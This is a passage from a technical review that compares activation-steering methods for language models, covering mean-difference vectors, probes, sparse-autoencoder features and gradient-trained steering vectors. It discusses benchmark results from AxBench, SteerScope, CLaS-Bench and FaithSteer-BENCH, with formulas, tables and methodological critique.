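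SteerScope also measures *sample efficiency*, the share of a method's full gain that remains with fewer training texts. In the 9B model, the mean difference kept a relatively large share with a few examples, while ReFT-r1 and A-PSR needed more to approach their full gains. The mean difference's full gain was small, however, and with 24 texts per concept it gained 0.21, compared with 0.23 for ReFT-r1, 0.58 for RePS and 0.91 for A-PSR. In the 2B model it gained only 0.03, and the standard deviation of a concept's gain across different draws of 24 texts averaged 0.04.

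### Old models, artificial concepts and an automated judge

Both benchmarks test only the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, a model family from 2024. Current models are far more capable, and the ranking of methods may change with capability. In AxBench, the average score for prompting rose from 0.71 in the smaller model to 1.07 in the larger one, while the score for the mean difference stayed at 0.24. In SteerScope, both methods improved. If stronger models mainly get better at following instructions, prompting's lead should grow, but two small models are not enough to establish a trend.

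The choice of concepts also limits what the results show. Wu and colleagues note that Neuronpedia's descriptions are often about particular tokens and miss more abstract properties. To score well, a model may have to mention rental equipment while still answering a prompt about something else. This tests control over content, but making a model more truthful or less willing to refuse doesn't require inserting a new topic. The results cover many more concepts than the earlier studies did, though not necessarily the ones that matter most for safety.

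GPT-4o-mini rates the answers in both benchmarks. In AxBench it also wrote the positive training texts and the steering prompts, so methods that reproduce the way it describes a concept may have an advantage. To validate the judge, Wu and colleagues had five people rate 30 steered answers each. According to Yang and colleagues, the correlation was 0.58 between the judge and the people and 0.57 among the people themselves. The judge was thus about as reliable as a single human rater, and neither was very reliable. Averaging over thousands of answers reduces random error but does not remove a bias that the ratings share.

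The ratings printed with one AxBench example look clearly wrong. The model is meant to explain natural selection in cheerful terms, but under strong steering it writes about picnics, laughter and music without mentioning evolution. The output is rated 0 for the concept and 2 for relevance, when one would expect the reverse. This may be a copying error, since the same three ratings appear under the previous example.

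### Steering the language of the answer

*CLaS-Bench* (Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of the problem with judges by testing steering on the language of the answer, which software can recognise reliably. It contains 70 questions in each of 32 languages, and the model is steered towards each of the 32. A language classifier checks the language of the answer, a Qwen model rates its relevance, and the combined score is the harmonic mean of the two scores.

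| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: right language | Llama 3.1 8B: relevance | Llama 3.1 8B: combined | Aya Expanse 8B: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 83.5% | 85.5% | 84.5% | 83.1% |
| Prompting in English | 54.8% | 88.5% | 67.7% | 90.2% |
| Probe weights | 34.0% | 85.2% | 48.6% | 15.0% |
| Mean difference of SAE features | 29.5% | 74.3% | 42.3% | – |
| Discriminant | 13.9% | 79.3% | 23.6% | 11.1% |

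In Llama, the mean difference and the probe steered the model at the same layer with pushes of the same length. Answers steered with the probe were just as relevant, but far fewer were in the right language. A push of that length along the probe evidently did little damage and had little effect, so a longer one might have done better. The mean difference was clearly more effective at equal length, as one would expect if the model responds mainly to the component of a push along the mean difference, but the result doesn't show how the two compare at equal side effects.

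The methods also used different data. Gurgurov and colleagues computed the mean difference from the source language to the target language, using 10 million tokens of each. The probe and the discriminant used much less data and compared the target language with a mixture of the others, so their directions do not specifically lead away from the source language.

The mean difference outperformed prompting in Llama but not in Aya, a multilingual model. Llama often ignored the added instruction. When the instruction was to respond in English to a question in another language, prompting scored only 7.1 per cent in Llama, compared with 95.9 for the mean difference. In Aya, prompting scored 93.4 on the same task. Even in Llama, prompting was better for some low-resource languages, such as Maltese, where it scored 68.7 and the mean difference 15.6.

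### Keeping one strength for every condition

In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) choose one strength per method and keep it while they change the prompts, because in practice nobody can retune the strength for each new prompt. They compare contrastive activation addition (CAA, a mean difference) with inference-time intervention (ITI) and two methods based on principal components, using multiple-choice questions and older models from the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma families.

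On unchanged questions, CAA and ITI did about equally well. Averaged over hallucination and refusal in four models, CAA raised the probability of the desired answer from 0.58 to 0.68, and ITI raised it to 0.70. ITI can use either probe weights or a mean difference, so this does not cleanly compare probe directions with mean-difference directions. The methods differed more in side effects. On refusal, CAA met the benchmark's standard for preserving performance on unrelated tests in all four models, and ITI met it in none. Neither met the standard for control, which combines the level reached, the improvement and its consistency. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) examines a different kind of side effect, such as whether steering against hallucination makes a model more sycophantic.

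Encoding the prompts in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits, was the most damaging change. In Llama 2 7B, the probability of the desired answer on refusal fell from 0.77 to 0.51 for both CAA and ITI. But Ding and colleagues measure robustness by dividing the steered model's score on the altered questions by its score on the original ones, and they don't compare it with an unsteered model on the altered questions. A model that can't read Base64 would score about 0.5 with or without steering, because it would have to guess between two answers.

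## Sparse-autoencoder features as steering directions

In both AxBench and SteerScope, steering with a single SAE feature worked worse than steering with the mean difference. A single feature could in principle work better, because the right one would leave out the confounds that a mean difference includes.

### What the mean difference contains

An autoencoder rebuilds an activation $h$ as a sum of decoder vectors $d_j$, each multiplied by its feature's activity $f_j(h)$, plus a constant and an error $e(h)$. If we average this over the texts with the concept and subtract the average over the texts without it, the constant cancels:

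$$\delta=\sum_j\big(\bar f_j^{+}-\bar f_j^{-}\big)\,d_j+\big(\bar e^{+}-\bar e^{-}\big).$$

The mean difference therefore contains the decoder vector of every feature whose average activity differs between the classes. If the favourable film reviews are also longer, the mean difference might contain 3 times a sentiment vector plus 2 times a length vector. Steering with the sentiment vector alone would leave length out. The decoder vectors are also learned from billions of tokens of text, so a chance pattern in a few hundred reviews can't distort them.

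Steering with a sparse-autoencoder feature requires a dictionary entry for the concept, and there may not be one. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built synthetic activations from known features, and their autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of those features. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, write that some concepts have no single entry and that narrow ones may appear only in extremely large dictionaries.

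Even if a suitable feature exists, a wrong description can make it hard to find. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that detects Italian subjects with an AUROC of 0.989. Its automatic description is "names of researchers and scientific authors", so searching the descriptions for Italy would not find it.

Even if a feature's description correctly names the concept that activates it, steering with the feature may not produce that concept. Chalnev and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma 2 2B that activates on months following a day, such as "January" in "1st of January". Steering with its decoder vector makes the model write years, because a year usually comes after the month.

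### Features that detect and features that produce

During training, a feature's decoder vector learns to help reconstruct the activations on which the encoder detects that feature. But the activation at a word such as "January" also contains information that later layers use to predict the next word. Steering with a decoder vector that reconstructs this activation well may therefore make the model more likely to produce words that follow the concept.

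Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, use separate scores for what a feature responds to and what it makes the model write. They first multiply a feature's decoder vector by the model's output matrix, which gives the 20 tokens that the vector would promote most if no further layers intervened. The *input score* is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among these 20. For the *output score*, they steer strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and look at the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens. If it has probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, the score is the change that steering causes in

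$$\Big(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p .$$

A score near 1 means steering makes one of the feature's own tokens almost certain to come next. Computing the score takes one forward pass per feature and no labelled texts.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and near-zero output scores, while those in the last third tended to show the reverse. Few features scored highly on both. One feature in layer 8 is active on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is 0.000005. Steering strongly with it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Steering with a layer 22 feature for hair, which has an output score of 0.81, produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

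This helps explain why choosing features by AUROC improved detection in AxBench but not steering. A feature's AUROC depends only on its encoder. But a small push along the decoder vector $d_j$ changes the outcome by $r\cdot d_j$, where $r$ is now the readout, the gradient of the outcome with respect to the activation. The positive and negative texts in AxBench also had different authors, so a feature that responds to GPT-4o-mini's style could score well even if it was unrelated to the concept.

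Arad and colleagues then used output scores to filter the features that AxBench had tested in Gemma 2 9B. The table compares their results with Wu and colleagues' results. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small matrices added to its weights.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, original result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
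| SAE features, output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE features, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Mean difference, original result | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1, original result | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, original result | 0.602 | 0.580 |

At layer 31, three quarters of the improvement over the original result appeared before any filtering. Arad and colleagues suggest this could be because they drew different instructions or because the judge's ratings are unstable. Either could have raised the mean difference's score too, but they did not rerun that method. The filter also removes every concept whose feature fails the test, so the filtered average covers fewer concepts than the other averages, which include all 500. A fair comparison would rerun the mean difference on only the concepts that remain.

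### Labels from Stack Exchange

Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that poor labels were limiting the performance of SAE features. They replaced the automatic descriptions with the tags that people give their posts on 11 Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums, which cover subjects such as cooking, law and physics.

For each post, they computed the share of tokens on which a feature was active, and counted the feature as predicting a tag if that share exceeded a threshold. They then scored each pair of feature and tag at the best of 19 thresholds by

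$$F_1^{c}=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+c\,FP+FN},\qquad c=\frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)} .$$

$TP$ counts the correct predictions of the tag, $FP$ the false alarms and $FN$ the posts that the feature missed. The share of posts with the tag is $\pi$, and Jørgensen and Hansen set $\pi_0$ to 0.001. With $c=1$, the formula gives the ordinary F1. For a tag on 5 per cent of posts, $c$ is about 53, so one false alarm counts as much as 53 missed posts. The score therefore favours features that are rarely active for long on posts without the tag. AUROC does not favour them in this way, because it weights both kinds of error equally.

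Jørgensen and Hansen dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, then kept the 50 best tag-feature pairs. They used these features to steer Gemma 2 9B at layers 17 and 32, with instructions and ratings like AxBench's. For each feature, they tried 20 steering strengths, chose the best on 15 of 20 instructions, measured the result on the other five, and repeated this with different splits. They present tuning the strength for each feature as a change from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues also chose a strength for each concept, using five instructions.

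On several forums, the features' overall scores were about equal to AxBench's score for LoRA, while prompting still scored higher. The gap between features and prompting had mostly closed on the concept rating alone, so most of the remaining gap must come from fluency and instruction-following. When the model was steered with an alcohol feature and asked how to say "good evening" in French, it answered correctly and then warned against excessive drinking. Steering with a China feature turned an answer about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, into a guide to Beijing. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model.

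In their further tests, removing the filter on output scores lowered the results only modestly, and features from denser autoencoders steered about as well as those from sparse ones. The selected features also steered better than random ones when both kept their original Neuronpedia descriptions. This suggests that wrong labels explain only part of AxBench's low scores, and that choosing features that match a topic closely apparently also selects features that can produce it. In Arad and colleagues' results, by contrast, the output score accounted for most of the improvement at layer 20. The topics may explain the difference, since a feature that is active throughout posts about baseball probably also promotes words about baseball.

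The experiment shows that some SAE features steer much better than AxBench's averages suggest. It is weaker evidence that SAE features outperform the mean difference, which Jørgensen and Hansen did not test on their concepts. AxBench starts with a given concept and measures how well each method can produce it. Jørgensen and Hansen instead started with everything people discuss on a forum and kept the 50 topics that the dictionary matched best. A user who wants a particular behaviour, such as honesty, cannot choose the concept to suit the dictionary.

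The new concepts were also easier. Prompting improved too when the labels were tags, possibly because a word like "baseball" makes a clearer prompt than many Neuronpedia descriptions. The LoRA score was measured on AxBench's concepts and layers, and might also have risen with the new concepts. The labelled posts used to find the features were enough to compute a mean difference for each tag, so the method loses the autoencoder's advantage of not needing labels. It also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with that model's public autoencoders.

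### Comparisons on the same task

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, compared sparse-autoencoder features with activation-difference vectors on the same tasks. For each instruction, such as "answer in JSON", Xie looked for features that are often among the most active at the end of prompts with the instruction but not at the end of prompts without it. Xie tested whether steering could replace the instruction.

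For answers in JSON, the mean difference succeeded on 97.6 per cent of prompts. Three features whose descriptions mention JSON succeeded on 43.9, 25.6 and 0 per cent. Adding the word "JSON" to the prompt succeeded on 67.1 per cent. For answers in lower case, the mean difference succeeded on 95.6 per cent, and two features succeeded on 91.1 and 92.2 per cent. All three did better than a written instruction, which succeeded on 80.0 per cent. Neither feature's description is related to lower case, so a search by description would have missed them.

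Xie reports that steering with a feature associated with reasoning outperformed steering with the mean difference on mathematical problems. Xie reduced the steering strength with each new token, because constant steering along the feature made the model repeat single words. A single feature is better suited to starting a step-by-step solution than to maintaining a format throughout the answer.

A vector can also combine many features. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested several rules for using labelled texts to choose the features. One rule keeps the features whose average activity differs most between the classes, which are those with the largest coefficients in the formula for $\delta$. The table gives the success rate on three tasks: deciding between conflicting sources of knowledge, changing sentiment and avoiding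 toxic text.

| Vector | Llama 2 7B: conflicts | Llama 2 7B: sentiment | Llama 2 7B: toxicity | Gemma 2 2B: conflicts | Gemma 2 2B: sentiment | Gemma 2 2B: toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1 | 38.2 | 62.8 | 41.1 | 38.5 | 62.5 |
| Mean difference | 63.6 | 45.0 | 67.9 | 60.3 | 42.5 | 70.8 |
| Probe weights | 65.4 | 47.6 | 71.4 | 42.4 | 44.8 | 63.5 |
| SAE features with the largest differences | 68.5 | 59.7 | 80.8 | 58.5 | 46.9 | 73.8 |
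| The same, with neighbours | 68.6 | 62.7 | 85.3 | 59.7 | 47.5 | 73.8 |

The SAE vector did better than the mean difference in five of six cases. The exception was knowledge conflicts in Gemma, where the mean difference beat all eight SAE vectors that Liu and colleagues tried. The largest gains came with lower fluency. For sentiment in Llama, the SAE vector lowered the fluency score from 4.43 to 3.98, while the mean difference lowered it only to 4.37, so part of the SAE vector's lead may come from stronger steering. Unlike in most earlier experiments, probe weights also steered better than the mean difference on all three tasks in Llama, but they had almost no effect on two of the three in Gemma.

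Liu and colleagues also found that a larger difference in activity does not reliably mean a larger effect. They kept the 50 highest-ranked features and added 50 drawn at random from the next 100. Some of the resulting sets steered better than the top 100 features. They attribute this to autoencoders splitting one concept into several similar features, some of which rank low. The "neighbours" in the table are features whose vectors resemble those of the top-ranked ones, and adding them helped by 0 to 4.5 points.

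### Cleaning a mean difference

Even if a mean difference is a sum of features, passing it through the encoder fails to identify its parts so that the unwanted ones can be removed. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) shows why, using a mean difference for corrigibility from Gemma 2 2B. When this vector was encoded, the two most active features had values of 95.0 and 36.3. The same two features were also the most active for a vector of zeros, with values of 89.1 and 35.9.

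These values come almost entirely from the encoder's offset $b_{\text{enc}}$. Ordinary activations share a large common component, and the offset compensates for it. The first feature has an offset of 86.2 because activations are usually strongly negative along its direction. Subtracting two averages removes the common component, and lengthening the resulting vector doesn't restore it, so the offset has nothing to compensate for.

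The encoder also cannot return negative values. Of the features active on the corrigibility prompts, 51.2 per cent were more active on the negative prompts, so they should have negative coefficients. The encoder sets these coefficients to zero and may activate an unrelated feature instead. For example, one feature was strongly active on the negative prompts. Its vector had a cosine of −0.82 with that of a second feature, which was rarely active on positive or negative prompts. Encoding the mean difference activated the second feature, as though steering promoted it.

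Mayne and colleagues propose encoding the positive and negative activations separately and subtracting afterwards. This gives the coefficients $\bar f_j^{+}-\bar f_j^{-}$ in the formula for $\delta$, negative ones included. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, use the same coefficients for cleaning. They keep the $k$ features with the largest absolute differences, set the others to zero, rebuild the activations and then compute the mean difference or fit a probe. They add the autoencoder's error back, so their cleaned mean difference is

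$$\delta_k=\sum_{j\in\text{top }k}\big(\bar f_j^{+}-\bar f_j^{-}\big)\,d_j+\big(\bar e^{+}-\bar e^{-}\big).$$

A confound can survive if it differs strongly between the classes or if the autoencoder fails to reconstruct it.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on six behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, including refusal and sycophancy. The plain mean difference raised the share of desired answers by 19.7 percentage points on average. After cleaning, the average gain was 25.7 points with the best of four values of $k$ chosen for each behaviour, but between 19.0 and 23.3 with one value for all six. Each behaviour was tested on only 50 prompts, so a single answer changes its figure by 2 points. With one value of $k$ for all behaviours, cleaning reduced the probe's average gain from 17.3 points to between 12.3 and 16.3. When Zhao and colleagues put the discarded features back in increasing amounts, steering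 with the mean difference generally got worse.

### Aiming a vector at a feature

Chalnev and colleagues use the autoencoder to measure the effects of steering instead of supplying the vector. They steer a model with a vector $x$, let it write, run the text through the unsteered model and record how much the activity of each feature has changed. After doing this for 50,000 vectors, they fit a linear prediction of the changes,

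$$\hat y=xM+b .$$

The predicted change in feature $j$ is $x\cdot M_j+b_j$, where $M_j$ is a column of $M$. For a steering vector $x$ of fixed length, this is largest when $x$ points along $M_j$. The column therefore estimates the readout for "feature $j$ appears in the text", and the feature's decoder vector need not resemble it. The method also subtracts the direction $Mb$ to counteract changes that steering tends to cause regardless of the vector used.

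They tested the method on nine topics in Gemma 2 2B, prompting it with the words "I think". The score was a topic rating multiplied by a coherence rating. The average score at each method's best strength was 0.36 for the aimed vector, 0.22 for the mean difference and 0.13 for the feature's own decoder vector. The aimed vector did best on seven topics, and the mean difference scored higher or tied on the other two. Some of the gap comes from London, a topic that neither of the other methods could make the model mention. Without London, the average is 0.34 for the aimed vector and 0.24 for the mean difference. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the aimed vector was again better on average, but the mean difference sometimes did better.

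The method steers better than the decoder vector for the same target feature, which supports the idea that many features fail at steering because they detect a concept without causing the model to produce it. But it takes a lot of compute, because the model has to generate text under thousands of different steering interventions. It also requires the sparse autoencoder to have a feature for the concept.

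Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, avoids generating text. The method describes a set of texts by how often each feature is active. If feature $i$ is active with probability $p_i$ in one set and $q_i$ in another, the difference between the sets is

$$J=\sum_i\Big[H\!\Big(\frac{p_i+q_i}{2}\Big)-\frac{H(p_i)+H(q_i)}{2}\Big],$$

where $H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$ is the entropy. This is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, summed over features. A change from 10 to 30 per cent counts for about 0.032, while one from 40 to 60 per cent counts for 0.020, although both are 20 points.

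Morise looks for the vector that brings the model's activations closest to the target texts by this measure. The calculation passes a candidate vector $v$ back through the encoder and assumes that feature $i$'s probability changes in proportion to

$$p_i(1-p_i)\,(W_{\text{enc}}v)_i .$$

The algorithm accounts for the other features that a decoder vector activates, which a ranking by mean differences ignores. It adds features one at a time and excludes any that would move the activations too far from those on ordinary text.

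In the main test, a model writes a question about a topic, and steering sets the kind of question, such as one about causes or alternatives. In Gemma 2 9B at layer 31, the share of questions of the right kind averaged 95 per cent across seven kinds, compared with 88 for Zhao and colleagues' method and 82 for prompting. At layer 20, the two steering methods were about equal, at 87 and 86 per cent. Morise reports results at the steering strength that worked best for each kind of question on the evaluation data, which favours steering over a single fixed prompt. Questions about scope also lower prompting's average, because it reached only 26 per cent on them. The experiments don't include a plain mean difference, so they don't show whether the method's added complexity is justified.

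In a second test, Morise steered a model towards harmless replies to jailbreak prompts. Many of the features the algorithm chose first were about equally active in harmful and harmless replies, and six of the top ten responded to general phrases such as "It's important". Ranking by mean difference would have placed such features low, but the version of the method that used them had the highest overall safety ratings of those tested.

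### Features as classifiers

Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE features with ordinary probes on 113 data sets, mostly in Gemma 2 9B. For the SAE probes, they took the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. The ordinary probes were five kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression. To imitate a practitioner, they used validation data to choose the best method for each data set, once with SAE probes among the options and once without.

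With up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 data sets, but including SAE probes among the candidates slightly lowered the average test AUROC. Including them did not help with few examples or unbalanced classes either. When Kantamneni and colleagues flipped some training labels, SAE probes again had no advantage over logistic regression in a direct comparison.

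Other researchers had earlier found a slight advantage for SAE probes that use each feature's highest value over the whole text. Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced such an advantage with a weak comparison, in which the ordinary probes could not combine tokens. SAE probes on the last token beat the ordinary methods on 2.2 per cent of data sets. Using the highest values raised this to 19.6 per cent, but it fell to 8.7 per cent when the ordinary probes could also combine tokens, with learned weights.

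SAE probes also often did worse than logistic regression on new kinds of text. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French, because it does not activate on the French phrase. A feature can therefore be accurate on one kind of text and still capture only part of a concept.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe similar results for harmful requests in a 2025 forum post. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts, some of which contained jailbreaks or additions that made a harmful-looking request innocuous, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other data sets with new jailbreaks. A linear probe had an AUROC above 0.999 on the new prompts. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Further training the autoencoders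 on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The autoencoder's reconstructions left out some of the information. A linear probe on the reconstructed activations scored less than 0.001 AUROC below a probe on the original activations for the training prompts, but 0.048 below it for the new prompts. After these and other negative results, Smith and colleagues made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

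Marks, a co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, objected in a comment that the experiment tests whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few concepts. That may be false, he argued, so even a perfect autoencoder might not give better classifiers. The objection does not apply to the probe on rebuilt activations, which uses the whole reconstruction. The results from Smith and colleagues and from Kantamneni and colleagues show that trained probes detect better than SAE features, but neither group tested a plain mean difference, so they do not show how it compares with either method.

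Both groups did find features useful for inspecting data. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for telling harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed such differences from the data before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature whose predictions often differed from the labels in a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and were often correct when they did. On the sentences that at least two of three language models flagged as mislabelled, this single feature was more accurate than logistic regression trained on the original labels. However, logistic regression could also identify mislabelled sentences, so finding them did not require an autoencoder.

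## Steering vectors trained to change the output

Arad and colleagues improved steering with SAE features by testing what each feature makes the model write and choosing among them on that basis. Gradient descent can instead train a new steering vector, adjusting all $d$ of its numbers until the frozen model produces the wanted output.

### One update step

Each step starts with a prompt, an example response and a steering strength $\alpha$. The training program runs the model on the prompt and response together and adds $\alpha v$ to the activation of every token at the chosen layer. It computes a loss from the probabilities that the steered model gives the response's tokens. Backpropagation then finds the gradient $g_t$ of the loss with respect to each token's activation. Every activation contains $\alpha v$, so the gradient for the vector is

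$$\nabla_v L=\alpha\sum_t g_t ,$$

and plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ replaces $v$ by $v-\eta\,\alpha\sum_t g_t$.

Suppose the log-odds of "great" over "terrible" equal the first coordinate of a film review's activation. For a negative review at $-1$, the model gives "great" a probability of 0.27. With $\alpha=\eta=1$, the first step takes $v$ from $(0,0)$ to $(0.73,0)$, which raises the probability to 0.43, and the second takes it to $(1.30,0)$, which raises it to 0.57. Further steps keep increasing the first coordinate of $v$, because a larger value always makes "great" slightly more probable, while the second stays at 0 because the log-odds don't depend on it.

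A probe trained from zero on balanced classes first moves along the mean difference. A steering vector trained from zero first moves along the average readout, the direction to which the output responds most. (The optimiser Adam rescales each coordinate, so its first step keeps only the signs of the readout.)

### What the objectives reward

The supervised steering vector is trained to maximise the likelihood of the example responses. This objective includes every word of a response, even words that have nothing to do with the concept.

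ReFT-r1, from AxBench, also uses the vector for detection. It gives each token the score $a_t=\max(0,v\cdot h_t)$ and uses the average of the $k$ largest scores as the steering strength. The loss is the likelihood loss plus a penalty on all the other scores. The same vector therefore has to score highly on a few tokens and make the response more probable when added.

Preference objectives compare two answers to the same prompt, a steered answer $y^c$ that contains the concept and an ordinary answer $y$. An earlier method, BiPO, rewards a vector for raising the probability of $y^c$ more than that of $y$, both relative to the unsteered model. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, suspect that this keeps the vector too close to the model's usual behaviour. A programming answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge is very improbable to begin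 with. Their own objective, RePS, drops the comparison with the unsteered model. Its first part is

$$\Delta^{+}=\frac{\beta}{|y^c|}\log p_v(y^c\mid x)-\frac{1}{|y|}\log p_v(y\mid x),\qquad \beta=\max\big(\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(y^c\mid x),\,1\big),$$

where $p_v$ is the steered model, $p$ the unsteered one and $|y|$ the number of tokens in $y$. A second part, $\Delta^-$, swaps the roles of the answers and removes any positive component along $v$ from the activations, so that the ordinary answer should win. Training minimises $-\log\sigma(\Delta^+)-\log\sigma(\Delta^-)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function.

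The weight $\beta$ on the steered answer's term is often far larger than 1. If the steered answer is 100 nats less probable than the ordinary one, $\beta$ is 100, and the first part of RePS behaves almost like likelihood training. If $\beta$ were 1, whatever the two answers have in common would largely cancel in the update, much as length cancels in a contrast pair.

### Why training should beat averaging, and how it can fail

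For small pushes, the best direction depends on the readout and on how harmful the side effects are. The mean difference contains no information about either. Training measures the readout at the length at which the vector will be used. The loss also covers some side effects, since a push that breaks grammar makes the rest of the response improbable. But it covers only damage that shows in the training responses, so a vector can ruin the model's arithmetic without penalty if none of those responses contain arithmetic.

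The vector may also learn a feature of the responses other than the intended concept. For an online gambling concept, one training answer in Wu, Yu and colleagues' data describes noble houses from a fantasy series using several similes about slot machines and roulette. A vector could lower the loss by making similes in general more likely.

Interventions only slightly more flexible than a fixed vector can overfit. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a one-dimensional intervention whose strength depends on the activation could learn to steer Gemma 2 2B on the training instructions but fail on new ones. AxBench draws its training instructions for mathematics and code concepts from those fields but tests on general instructions. Wu, Yu and colleagues suspect that this mismatch hurts trained methods more than prompting.

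The loss also doesn't require the vector to work through the pathway that the model normally uses. A vector that works through a dormant pathway, of the kind Makelov and colleagues describe, can lower the loss just as well if it makes the response more probable.

### What went wrong with the plain supervised vector

In AxBench, the likelihood-trained vector averaged 0.026 out of 2, below every other method. The objective was not the cause, because Wu, Yu and colleagues, whose team overlaps with AxBench's, later used the same objective and averaged 0.65 on the same four sets of concepts, compared with 0.24 for the mean difference.

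Bao and colleagues attribute the original failure to training with a fixed strength of 1. Wu, Yu and colleagues instead draw a new strength at every step from the even numbers between 2 and 20. The learned vectors have a length of about 20 to 30, and multiplying them by these strengths makes them roughly as long as the activations. At a strength of 1, the vector itself would have to grow that long, and training may be too short for that. In Gemma 2 2B, likelihood training takes about 36 updates with a learning rate that falls from 0.04 to zero. Adam can then move each of the 2,304 coordinates by roughly 0.7 in total, so the vector can't get much longer than 35.

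The right learning rate therefore depends on the size of the activations. *How to get the best and fairest performance out of your ASR* (2026) found the same for speech recognition. It trained vectors with a learning rate of 0.05 for HuBERT, whose activations are large, and 0.001 for wav2vec 2.0.

AxBench also seems to have applied the vector too strongly at test time, so the fixed training strength is probably not the whole explanation. The later work changed the test strengths too, and it chose training settings by how well the vectors steered rather than how well they detected concepts. Wu, Yu and colleagues found that scores varied much more from one setting to another when they trained without sampled strengths. A fixed strength therefore seems to make the results more sensitive to the training settings, and AxBench happened to use bad ones. This fits the result in SteerScope, where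 the plain vector was moderately successful in the smaller model.

Bao and colleagues also train the strength. In each step, Adam changes every coordinate of $v$ by about its learning rate $\eta_v$ and the strength by about $\eta_\alpha$, so the joint effect on each coordinate of the push is about $\eta_v\eta_\alpha$. This product has to stay constant as the model width $d$ grows, or the effect will vanish or explode. They therefore scale $\eta_\alpha$ as $\sqrt d$ and $\eta_v$ as $1/\sqrt d$. With this method, they don't have to search for a strength after training.

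### Scores against the mean difference

The table gives AxBench overall scores from Wu, Yu and colleagues. The Gemma 3 results come from 100 concepts, longer answers and improved training data, so they are not comparable with the Gemma 2 columns.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
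| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| RePS vector | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| Likelihood vector | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| Mean difference | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | – | – |
| BiPO vector | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 | – | – |

RePS scored two to four times as high as the mean difference, but the comparison favoured RePS. Wu, Yu and colleagues copied the mean difference's scores from AxBench, where the positive and negative texts answer different instructions. RePS had 72 pairs of texts, each pair answering the same instruction. Such pairs would probably have improved the mean difference too. Each trained method also had 72 tuning runs, scored on three concepts from one of the test sets. All the methods used the same layers. The likelihood vector used less data than the mean difference because it needs only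 the positive texts.

SteerScope gives every method the same pairs, which removes most of these differences. RePS still gained more than twice as much as the mean difference in both models, so unequal data can't explain most of the gap.

BiPO's low scores show that training on outputs doesn't guarantee a good vector. Its comparison with RePS is confounded, though, because BiPO vectors were trained at a fixed strength of 1. In the larger Gemma 3 models, where RePS and plain likelihood were both tuned more, the advantage of RePS shrank to between 1 and 3 per cent.

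### Steering only four tokens of the prompt

Most steering vectors act on every token of the prompt and the answer. Bao and colleagues train a vector that they add only to the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. The vector still affects the answer because the answer's tokens attend to the altered ones.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Qwen2.5 32B, layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
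| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| Likelihood, all tokens, sampled strength | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.798 |
| Likelihood, all tokens, trained strength | 0.736 | 0.821 | 0.919 |
| Likelihood, four tokens, trained strength | 0.758 | 0.859 | 1.049 |
| Preference, all tokens, trained strength | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
| Preference, four tokens, trained strength | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |

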